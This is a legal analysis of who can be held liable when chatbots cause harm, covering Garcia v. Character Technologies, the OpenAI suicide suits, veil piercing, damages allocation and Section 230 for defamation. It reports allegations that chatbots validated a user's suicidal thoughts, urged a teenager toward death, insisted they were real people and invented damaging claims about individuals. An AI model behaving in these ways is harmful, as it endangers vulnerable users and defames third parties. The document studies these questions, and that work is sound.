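# Who Is Legally Responsible for Harm Done by a Chatbot: Model Builders, Licensors, Investors and Deployers

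## The companies behind a chatbot and the law that can reach them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Character Technologies' Character.AI, run on a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to compose replies. Some users and their families have sued over suicides, killings, delusions and false accusations in which they say a chatbot played a part. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve such suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. Their complaints contain large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*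 (2026).

Most of the private plaintiffs rely on tort law, which requires anyone who wrongfully injures another to pay compensation. Judges developed much of that law in cases about cars, drugs and construction machinery. It is awkward to apply to chatbots, partly because one company may have trained the model, another may run the app and a third may have paid for both.

### From training to user

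Character.AI is a useful example of this chain. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversation with the app's characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew its account of the companies' history from her complaint and took her allegations as true because the case was at an early stage.

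According to that account, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and put Character.AI online about a year later. In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the specialised chips that ran Character.AI's model, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Character Technologies raised $193 million from investors around the same time. In August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, it announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired the two founders along with several key employees.

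| Party | In the Character.AI case, as alleged | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder (trains the language model) | Character Technologies | Training data; safety tuning, meaning further training that steers the model away from dangerous replies |
| Licensor (lets another firm use its model for a fee) | Character Technologies, with Google as licensee | Licence terms, such as forbidden uses and required safeguards |
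| Cloud supplier | Google | Computing power and the conditions of supply |
| Investor | The funders of 2023; Google, through its note | Money, and whatever votes or board seats come with it |
| Deployer (offers the chatbot to users) | Character Technologies | System prompt, meaning standing instructions to the model; age checks; warnings; monitoring of conversations |
| User | Sewell Setzer III | What he typed and which characters he chose |

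One company often has several roles. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public, so a plaintiff does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the training or in the app. Google's role is less clear. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", which would make Google something close to a model builder as well as a supplier and financier. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the two companies are entirely separate and that Google did not create, design or manage the app or any part of it.

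Character.AI users also have some control, since they can create a custom character by entering a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleged that the result still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

### Careless conduct, defective design and missing warnings

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care (duty), failed to take it (breach), and thereby caused (causation) a real loss (damage).

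Duty was the contested element in *Garcia*. Florida law does not ordinarily oblige anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida also recognises a duty when an activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others that the defendant is in a position to control. Assuming the allegations were true, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that releasing Character.AI to the public met that standard. It applied this conclusion to "Defendants" as a group without determining which of them controlled what, so this part of the ruling is a weak guide to whether a cloud supplier or an investor would owe a duty if sued alone.

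To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, California jurors weigh what it knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures that would have reduced it, under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*. The company's own records are important evidence of what it knew. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them. If they can prove it, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

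Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker who took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The leading California case on defective design concerned a high-lift loader, a machine that raises heavy loads at building sites. Ray Barker was operating one on sloping ground when the load began to tip. He jumped clear, and a piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (stabilising arms), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that he had used it on unsuitable terrain and that seat belts would have slowed his escape.

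The California Supreme Court, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), threw out a jury verdict for the maker because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly, and it set out two ways to prove a design defect:

- The product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, even though the person was using it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably have foreseen.
- The benefits of the design do not outweigh its inherent dangers.

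Under the second test, the maker can explain the trade-offs behind a design, and a plaintiff can win even if any consumer could have seen the danger. Shamblin's parents plead both tests, alleging that ChatGPT fell short of what ordinary consumers expect and that OpenAI had safer designs available, such as ending conversations about self-harm or passing the user to real crisis help.

Language models make the second test harder to apply. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the model builder Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that a line of dialogue in a video game exists because a human programmed it, whereas nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. An engineer can point to the missing outrigger on a loader but cannot as easily point to the part of a model that produced a particular sentence. This difficulty matters mainly when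 the plaintiff blames the training. A missing age check and an app that never cuts a conversation off are familiar kinds of design choice, which the plaintiff can criticise without explaining how the model works internally.

A well-designed product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the company supplied the product, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm. Whether the company acted reasonably in not warning decides a negligence claim but is irrelevant to strict liability. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not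 alleged that she usually read warnings or restricted his use of technology. The court, again assuming her facts were true, knew of no authority that required her to allege this.

### A company's own acts and its owner's

All of these claims concern the defendant's own conduct. A company is a separate legal person, and its shareholders do not owe its debts merely because they own it. A plaintiff therefore has two ways to hold an investor, a parent company or a founder liable.

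One way is to show that the person or firm committed a wrong of its own. Florida's attorney general takes this route against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alleging that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. Garcia used it against Google. She accused Google of supplying a defective component and of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which means knowingly giving substantial help to its wrongdoing. Neither accusation depends on Google owning shares in Character Technologies.

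The other route is veil piercing, in which a court disregards the company's separate existence and holds its owners responsible for its liabilities. In Florida, the owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence and used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that misuse must have caused the injury. Owning and controlling all the stock is not enough. Garcia relied on this theory to bring Shazeer and De Freitas, who lived outside Florida, under the court's jurisdiction. She alleged that they had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety protocols and then returned to Google, leaving a shell behind. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said only that such allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. It gave her time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their objection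 after 90 days.

Some plaintiffs sue a company's owners before identifying them. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), in the San Francisco court, lists as defendants Altman, three OpenAI companies, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. To collect from any of those investors, Scott Winters will need proof of what that investor did or grounds to pierce the corporate veil.

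### Dividing a $10 million award

Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and finds the deployer, a start-up, 70% at fault and the model builder 30%. If both can pay, the deployer ends up paying $7 million and the model builder $3 million. Now suppose the deployer is insolvent.

The liability rule determines whether the victim or the remaining defendant bears the risk of the start-up's insolvency. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the entire award from either defendant, so the model builder pays $10 million. It then has a right of contribution, which lets it claim the $7 million it paid beyond its own share from the start-up, but the start-up has no money. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the model builder pays $3 million and the family goes without the other $7 million.

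California has mixed the two since voters adopted Proposition 51 in 1986. As the California Supreme Court explained in *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own percentage of non-economic losses such as pain, emotional distress and lost companionship. If the family's $10 million consists of $4 million in economic and $6 million in non-economic damages, the model builder pays the whole $4 million plus 30% of the $6 million, or $5.8 million, and the family loses the other $4.2 million. If a teenager dies, the parents' loss of their child's companionship may account for most of the award, and the model builder would then owe closer to $3 million.

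California courts make an exception when a single defective product causes the injury. They have declined to use Proposition 51 to divide liability by fault among the companies in that product's chain of distribution, as a state appeal court noted in *Wilgenbusch v. Metalclad Insulation LLC*. If a court treated the model builder and the start-up as part of one such chain, the model builder would again owe $10 million. A family facing an insolvent deployer therefore has a strong reason to plead a defective product as well as negligence.

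Companies can agree in advance how to divide any damages among themselves. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability, and a model builder might demand one from every deployer that licenses its model. Ontario's Negligence Act, which the Law Commission of Ontario quotes, expressly allows for such promises. It requires defendants to reimburse one another according to fault only "in the absence of any contract express or implied". With an indemnity from the start-up, the model builder could pass on even its own $3 million. But the family never signed that contract, so it can still collect from the model builder. If the start-up is insolvent, its indemnity is worth no more than a contribution claim against it.

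### What an early ruling decides

The court ruled in *Garcia* before a jury had weighed any of this evidence. The defendants had filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a suit at the start (the equivalent in California's state courts is a demurrer). A federal judge deciding such a motion accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, but not the legal conclusions. The judge then draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and considers whether those facts, if proved, would plausibly make the defendant liable. The court dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of her suit proceed.

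The ruling only allowed the suit to continue on these theories, and the judge could still have ended it before trial if the evidence proved too weak. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether Google knew of a defect, or how the defendants would have divided an award. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, points out that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and in July 2025 the court denied a motion to certify an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, which ended the prospect of a trial or a higher court's ruling.

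Some of the other early orders decide even less. The order coordinating the twelve California suits put them under common management without deciding fault. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the issue was the suit's overlap with related state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

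Defendants also have two arguments that could defeat a claim no matter how strong the evidence of carelessness is. The first is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech.

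The second is Section 230, a 1996 US law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the dispute is over whether the company behind it is an "information content provider", the statute's term for anyone who creates or develops the information in whole or in part.

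## Garcia v. Character Technologies: product or speech

In January 2025, Character Technologies made two arguments that could defeat much of Megan Garcia's suit without disputing her facts. It argued that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Character.AI is not a product. The second argument, if accepted, would end her strict liability claims. In its motion, quoted in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), the company likened the case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games".

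In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued on 21 May, Judge Anne Conway assumed that the facts alleged in Garcia's complaint were true. Sewell Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were romantic or sexual, and in some the characters made remarks about suicide. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked one of the characters what would happen if he came home to her now. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards. The order misprints the year of his death as 2025; Claims Journal's *Court Says Google,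 AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) gives the correct date, February 2024.

### When an app is a product

Florida allows strict liability claims only over a "product", but the rule its Supreme Court adopted does not define the word. The rule comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, and gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. In new situations, the Florida Supreme Court considers why strict liability exists and what other states have done. It has used this approach to extend the rule to injured bystanders and to firms that lease goods out.

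Courts have generally refused to extend product liability to ideas. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed a mother's claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from what the game expressed. An appeals court rejected a similar claim over *Dungeons & Dragons*. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents sued the makers of games, films and websites that they blamed for a school shooting in Kentucky. The appeals court held that the ideas recorded on a video cassette are not products, although the cassette itself is one and its maker would be liable if it caught fire.

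This distinction is hard to apply to apps because the user never receives a physical object such as a cassette. A California judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. Later that year, in a large group of suits over social media addiction, a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims about particular functions of the platforms because those functions were more like tangible goods than ideas.

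Conway relied most on a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the app was defective because it distracted the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the plaintiff was complaining about how it worked rather than about any idea in it. Conway also cited a 2024 recommendation in a suit against the dating app Grindr, which made the same distinction about the app's lack of age checks. Neither is strong authority, because *Brookes* is a trial court's decision and the parties dropped the Grindr case before a judge had adopted the recommendation.

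Garcia complained about both the app's design and the characters' words. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had ultimately harmed Sewell, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

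Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read it as finding that the app is a product if the defect is in its design. A student law review article, *The Listener’s First Amendment*, argues that Conway treated the app as a product to let the claims proceed, without holding that it is one. Her wording favours the first reading, but she had only allegations about how the app worked, and the evidence might have led her to draw the boundary elsewhere.

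### Sorting the complaint

The table sorts Garcia's main allegations by which side of Conway's line they fall on. The last column applies a stricter test, which is whether a jury could find the defect without objecting to anything a character wrote.

| Allegation | Conway's treatment | Separable from the words? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Yes |
| Users had no way to report a problem | Design | Yes |
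| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Partly; a filter has to sort replies by what they say |
| Characters had human mannerisms | Design | Partly; a "typing" signal is separable, a written stammer is not |
| Characters insisted they were real people | Not sorted; she let it support a deception claim | No |
| Characters made sexual remarks and remarks about suicide | Content | No |

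Age checks are Garcia's easiest case. A jury could decide that an app offering sexual role-play should keep 14-year-olds out, and the company could comply without changing what the characters write to adults. The words still matter to causation, because children would be kept out to stop them from reading those words. Bars similarly exclude children because of what they serve, but they can check identity cards without changing the drinks.

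The mannerisms are much harder to classify as product or speech. Garcia alleged that characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh" and stammered to convey nervousness. These are words in the reply, so the company could remove them only by changing how the model writes. In her ruling on Google, Conway described the alleged defect as the human-like nature of the language model, which led Sewell to read too much meaning into its text. That is a complaint about the writing, even though she listed it with the design defects.

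Her causal reasoning is also too broad, because almost any harmful message reaches someone through a design choice. The mother in the *Mortal Kombat* case could also have argued that her son's injury was possible only because the maker did not keep the game away from children. If that argument were enough, courts would have had little reason to dismiss the older cases.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, calls the distinction "illusory" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would hold that intangible things are never products. He also argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that a missing age check cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one.

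The Supreme Court has since weakened the last of these arguments. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where a large share of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The ruling ended the categorical ban on compulsory age checks, but it did not settle what a state may demand of a general chatbot. Goldman's argument about expression is stronger for a character's personality, which is plainly an expressive choice, than for a button for reporting a problem, which expresses very little.

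The distinction is therefore usable, though it puts fewer features on the design side than Conway did. It works where the company could fix the defect and still let a willing adult have the same conversation. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* reads the ruling roughly this way, as permitting claims about age checks and users' control over indecent content, and approves of it for avoiding the First Amendment problem. That reading leaves out the mannerisms, which Conway included. Automatic intervention when a user mentions suicide falls between design and speech. It is a familiar safety device, like a cut-off switch, but it has to react to what the user wrote and replace what the model would have written next.

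### Whether the output is speech

If chatbot output is protected speech, it matters much more which allegations concern its words, because those claims would face a constitutional barrier as well as the limits of product law. Conway analysed the defence in two steps.

The first question was whether Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights. Courts recognise a First Amendment right to receive speech, but a company normally cannot assert rights that belong to someone else. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers. It once let a beer vendor assert male customers' right to equal treatment in challenging a law that barred sales to men under 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what it could supply, so she allowed the company to assert its users' rights.

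Goldman suggests that the defendants had a tactical reason to rely on listeners' rights, since a company that says it is publishing a chatbot's words has a harder time denying that it is the publisher when someone sues it for defamation. But he thinks the defendants gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments by doing so and left unclear who, if anyone, was speaking. He also admits that he is uncomfortable defending a listener's right to receive messages to which the listener was allegedly addicted.

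The second step was whether there was any speech to receive. The defendants compared Character.AI's characters with the computer-controlled characters in video games and with people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that they had to explain how the output resembled those things. Video games earned protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Social media companies earned it because selecting and arranging other people's posts is expressive. The defendants had not explained, she wrote, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

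Conway looked to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about automation. If a company's staff decide to exclude posts supporting some position and write an algorithm to remove them, she wrote, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She then imagined owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case "at this stage of the litigation", and so was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

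One hypothetical is weak support for this reasoning. It comes from a concurrence, which is not binding law, as Goldman points out. Barrett was also writing about a company's right to speak by removing posts, whereas Character Technologies had invoked its users' right to listen. Conway had just accepted the users' right, quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. She therefore needed to explain why that right should depend on a human choice behind the speech, but she did not. Libertarian Guide's commentary finds a further inconsistency in her wording, since a few pages later she classed what the characters say under "ideas or expressions".

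The judge's caution is easier to defend than her reasoning. She had no evidence about how much Character Technologies' staff had shaped the characters' output, which is relevant if human choice matters at all. Her ruling left the company free to raise the free-speech defence again once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The case for and against protection

FIRE made the most direct argument for protecting chatbot output as speech in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). "Assembling words to convey coherent, intelligible messages and information is the essence of speech", it wrote, and using a new tool to assemble them doesn't change that. Most readers of a chatbot's poem or explanation of a tax rule would agree that they have received a poem or information. If a government could ban chatbots from discussing abortion or a war because no one was speaking, it would control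 a large part of what people read. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued in a June 2025 commentary that denying protection would deter the development of these tools (AEI, 2025).

Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her, said the chatbot's outputs "lack the human intention required for expression". Conway accepted only part of this argument. She agreed with the defendants that the usual test of intent applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to words, but she read the same cases as requiring even pure speech to be expressive.

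AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could satisfy the Supreme Court's test for incitement. That test requires words that are directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A language model has no purpose that a court knows how to prove, and its maker usually does not know what it will write. If courts treated its output as speech and then required proof of intent, a company whose software encouraged someone to do harm could be safer from liability than an employee who typed the same words. This is a good reason to doubt that courts can apply both full protection and its existing exceptions to chatbots unchanged, but a weaker reason to deny that the output is speech.

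The older media cases mostly favour the defendants. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) begins with two people who went foraging in 1988 with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product and that the publisher should have checked it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no general duty to verify what its authors write. The court also worried that liability without fault would deter people from sharing their ideas.

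Plaintiffs can also draw on the same opinion. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges accepted this because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another such tool. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom from a photograph comes close to fitting that description. Character.AI fits it less clearly, because a character that stays in role and holds the user's attention may be working as designed.

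*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best of the older cases for a plaintiff. A hired killer followed a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended the book to help criminals and knew they would use it. A chatbot company is unlikely to concede anything similar, so *Rice* helps mainly where a plaintiff can prove that people at the company knew what the product was doing and meant it to continue.

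None of these defendants was conversing with the person who was harmed. The publisher of the mushroom guide sold the same page to everyone and knew nothing about who was reading it. Character.AI composed replies for one boy in response to what he had just typed, and its systems processed both his messages and the replies. Rinkerman calls the difference between a chatbot with a personality and a library book "arguably critical". The difference seems most relevant to negligence, specifically to what the company could foresee and prevent. Having a single reader does not stop the chatbot's text from being speech, since letters and telephone calls also have a single recipient.

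### Claims outside the product rule

Conway's distinction between design and content limits only the product claims. Several other claims she allowed to proceed depend directly on what the characters wrote.

Garcia's negligence claim is the most important. Conway found no authority for treating the company's control over the app like a hospital's custody of a patient, so the duty of care rested on the foreseeable risk of releasing Character.AI. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, and that Google employees were concerned users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. In *James*, by contrast, the appeals court found that the makers of the games and films owed the Kentucky victims no duty, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that a player or viewer would respond by shooting his classmates. Garcia's case differed most from the older ones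 in alleging that the defendants knew the dangers, though she had yet to prove it.

She also claimed that the defendants had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. Breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. Conway let the claim proceed because both sides had offered only bare assertions about whether a text conversation can be a simulation. Goldman doubts that it can, and doubts that the companies had the knowledge and intent the statute requires. A third claim, under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, rested on the characters' claims to be real people. Goldman regards those lines as part of the fiction rather than marketing.

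If the output is protected speech, all three claims are vulnerable to a First Amendment defense that would not apply to a claim about age checks. The court's refusal to decide the speech question therefore helped Garcia more than its product ruling did.

Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, but Sewell interacted with the chatbot only through a screen. The conduct also had to be aimed at Garcia or take place in front of her, and she did not know what the app was like until after her son's death.

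### The refused appeal and the later cases

The defendants wanted a higher court to settle the speech question at once. Federal law allows an early appeal on a disputed and controlling point of law if an answer could end the case sooner. CDT and EFF, two digital rights groups, supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did FIRE. Conway declined to accept briefs from any of the four outside applicants, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia argued that the questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that answering them would do little to move the case along, as Mealey's *Family* (2025) reported.

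Judge Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal on 15 July 2025 because the case would go forward even if the higher court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). That fits her product ruling, since a claim about missing age checks could survive a finding that the characters' words are speech. The case settled before she returned to either the product question or the speech question.

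The approach of examining an app's features without first classifying the whole app has survived to a later stage of litigation in the social media suits. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026), in a California case brought by a user known as K.G.M., denied Meta's request for summary judgment on negligence and failure to warn. Summary judgment comes after the parties have gathered evidence, so those claims passed a harder test than Garcia's faced. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a method common to the social media litigation and *Garcia*, in which judges reject blanket defences and ask whether a design behaves like something product law already regulates. The lawyers Bosman, Park and Robinson likewise observe in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that courts have become more willing to treat AI as a product.

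Chatbot companies have not accepted this. In May 2026 Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That argument focuses on the outputs, which Conway agreed product law does not cover. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue defamation claims over what Google's chatbot had written about him, Claims Journal (2026) reported. A defamation claim makes sense only if the output is some kind of statement.

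OpenAI has made the broader argument that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product at all, in three suits before a federal court in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One of the plaintiffs, Vandana Joshi, anticipated this argument in her complaint, citing OpenAI's own descriptions of ChatGPT as a product, Rinkerman notes. A widow suing over the shooting has also argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge must apply the same Florida product law as Conway but does not have to follow her ruling.

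## Starbuck v. Google and Walters v. OpenAI: false statements and Section 230

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone other than its subject, that damages the subject's reputation. A defamation claim depends on what the chatbot wrote more than any other claim over a chatbot does. A defamation case also led Congress to pass Section 230. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamatory posts on its message board. Prodigy had deleted some distasteful posts, and the court reasoned that this made it the publisher of the posts it left up. The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, recounted in *FTC v. Accusearch* that critics objected that the ruling discouraged services from filtering anything, and that Congress overrode it.

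### The three conditions

The central sentence of Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, protects a company if it is a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", the claim treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of some information, and that information comes from "another information content provider". When all three conditions hold, no state can impose liability inconsistent with the protection, whether through ordinary tort law or a new statute. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

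Most chatbots easily meet the first condition. An interactive computer service gives multiple users access to a computer server, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI run on servers that users reach over the internet. In *Accusearch*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that a service must also let its users interact with one another. The Tenth Circuit was reluctant to add that requirement but did not decide the point. A company that only distributes a model for people to run on their own laptops would have more trouble meeting this condition, because those users share no server.

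The second condition is just as easy to meet in a defamation suit, because the whole complaint is that the company published something. It is difficult to meet when a plaintiff complains about a missing age check or an addictive feature.

Most of the dispute over chatbots therefore concerns the third condition. Because the statute counts any person or entity responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information, several people can be providers of the same sentence, and a company that is one of them has no protection for it. The words "person or entity" also prevent an easy escape. A chatbot is neither, so its owner cannot name the chatbot as the other provider. (That answer could become less simple. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a form of corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal reported.)

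### Contributing to what makes the content unlawful

Almost every website at least arranges its users' words on a page, so courts needed a way to distinguish ordinary handling from authorship. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, provided one in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website, which matched people looking for shared housing, made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then choose from a list which kinds of people they would live with. Fair-housing groups called this illegal discrimination.

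The court held that a site helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the discriminatory answers. It kept its protection for a box in which users could write whatever they liked, because it had not asked for anything discriminatory there. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still defend its conduct on other grounds, and Roommates.com eventually won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws do not govern the choice of a roommate.

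*Accusearch* extended the test to a company that paid for its content. Accusearch's website, Abika.com, sold confidential telephone records. The company hired researchers to find the records and knew they were obtaining them by fraud or other illegal means. Accusearch argued that it had created nothing, since the records came from the telephone companies. The Tenth Circuit replied that to "develop" something can mean to make it visible or usable, as with a photograph. To keep that broad definition from eliminating the protection, the court read "responsible" narrowly. It observed that the builder of a highway is not responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. Under the court's reading, a service is responsible only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content".

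The same opinion contains the best precedent for a chatbot company. In an earlier case, America Online displayed stock prices it had bought from a vendor, and some were wrong. The company whose share price it misreported sued and lost. The Tenth Circuit called America Online's conduct "neutral with respect to possible errors" because it had not asked for errors and had even emailed the vendor to request corrections. OpenAI and Google do not ask for errors either, and both try to reduce them.

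### Three answers about a treasurer

Suppose a local newspaper's website reports that police questioned a charity's treasurer about missing money, and someone asks a chatbot about her.

If the chatbot quotes the newspaper's sentence and the sentence is false, the company has a strong defence because the newspaper provided the information. Choosing which passage to show in reply to a question is close to what a search engine does when it displays an extract from a page.

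If the chatbot summarises the article and says that police charged her with theft, it has added a claim more damaging than the newspaper's report that she was questioned. That is a material contribution under *Roommates.com*, so the company should lose its protection for the added claim and keep it for the rest. A faithful paraphrase of even a defamatory article would be safer, because the damaging part would still come from the newspaper.

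Omissions are harder to classify. A summary might report that police questioned the treasurer but omit the article's statement that they cleared her. The *Roommates.com* court said that an editor has no immunity if he deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art. But that hypothetical editor intended to turn an innocent message into a libel, and no one could prove that a language model had such an aim. The better view is that intent should not matter, because the statutory definition depends on who is responsible for creating the information and does not mention intent. A defendant has some room to disagree under *Accusearch*, which refers to specific encouragement.

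Finally, suppose the chatbot writes that the treasurer embezzled $40,000 and cites a news story that does not exist. The only candidate for "another information content provider" then seems to be the user, who sometimes qualifies. Someone who tells a chatbot that the treasurer is a thief and asks for a letter saying so has supplied the libel. The same reasoning applies to advertising tools that rewrite a customer's copy. If a fraudster's draft promises to double investors' money, the promise is still the fraudster's after the tool improves the wording. But if the tool adds the promise, the company that runs it has contributed what makes the advertisement fraudulent.

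### Whether a model only assembles other people's words

A model builder can argue that even the invented accusation came from others, because the model was trained on text that other people wrote and no employee composed or approved the sentence. The statute gives this argument some support. Its definition of a service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "reorganize" it, and summarizing content is a way of digesting it.

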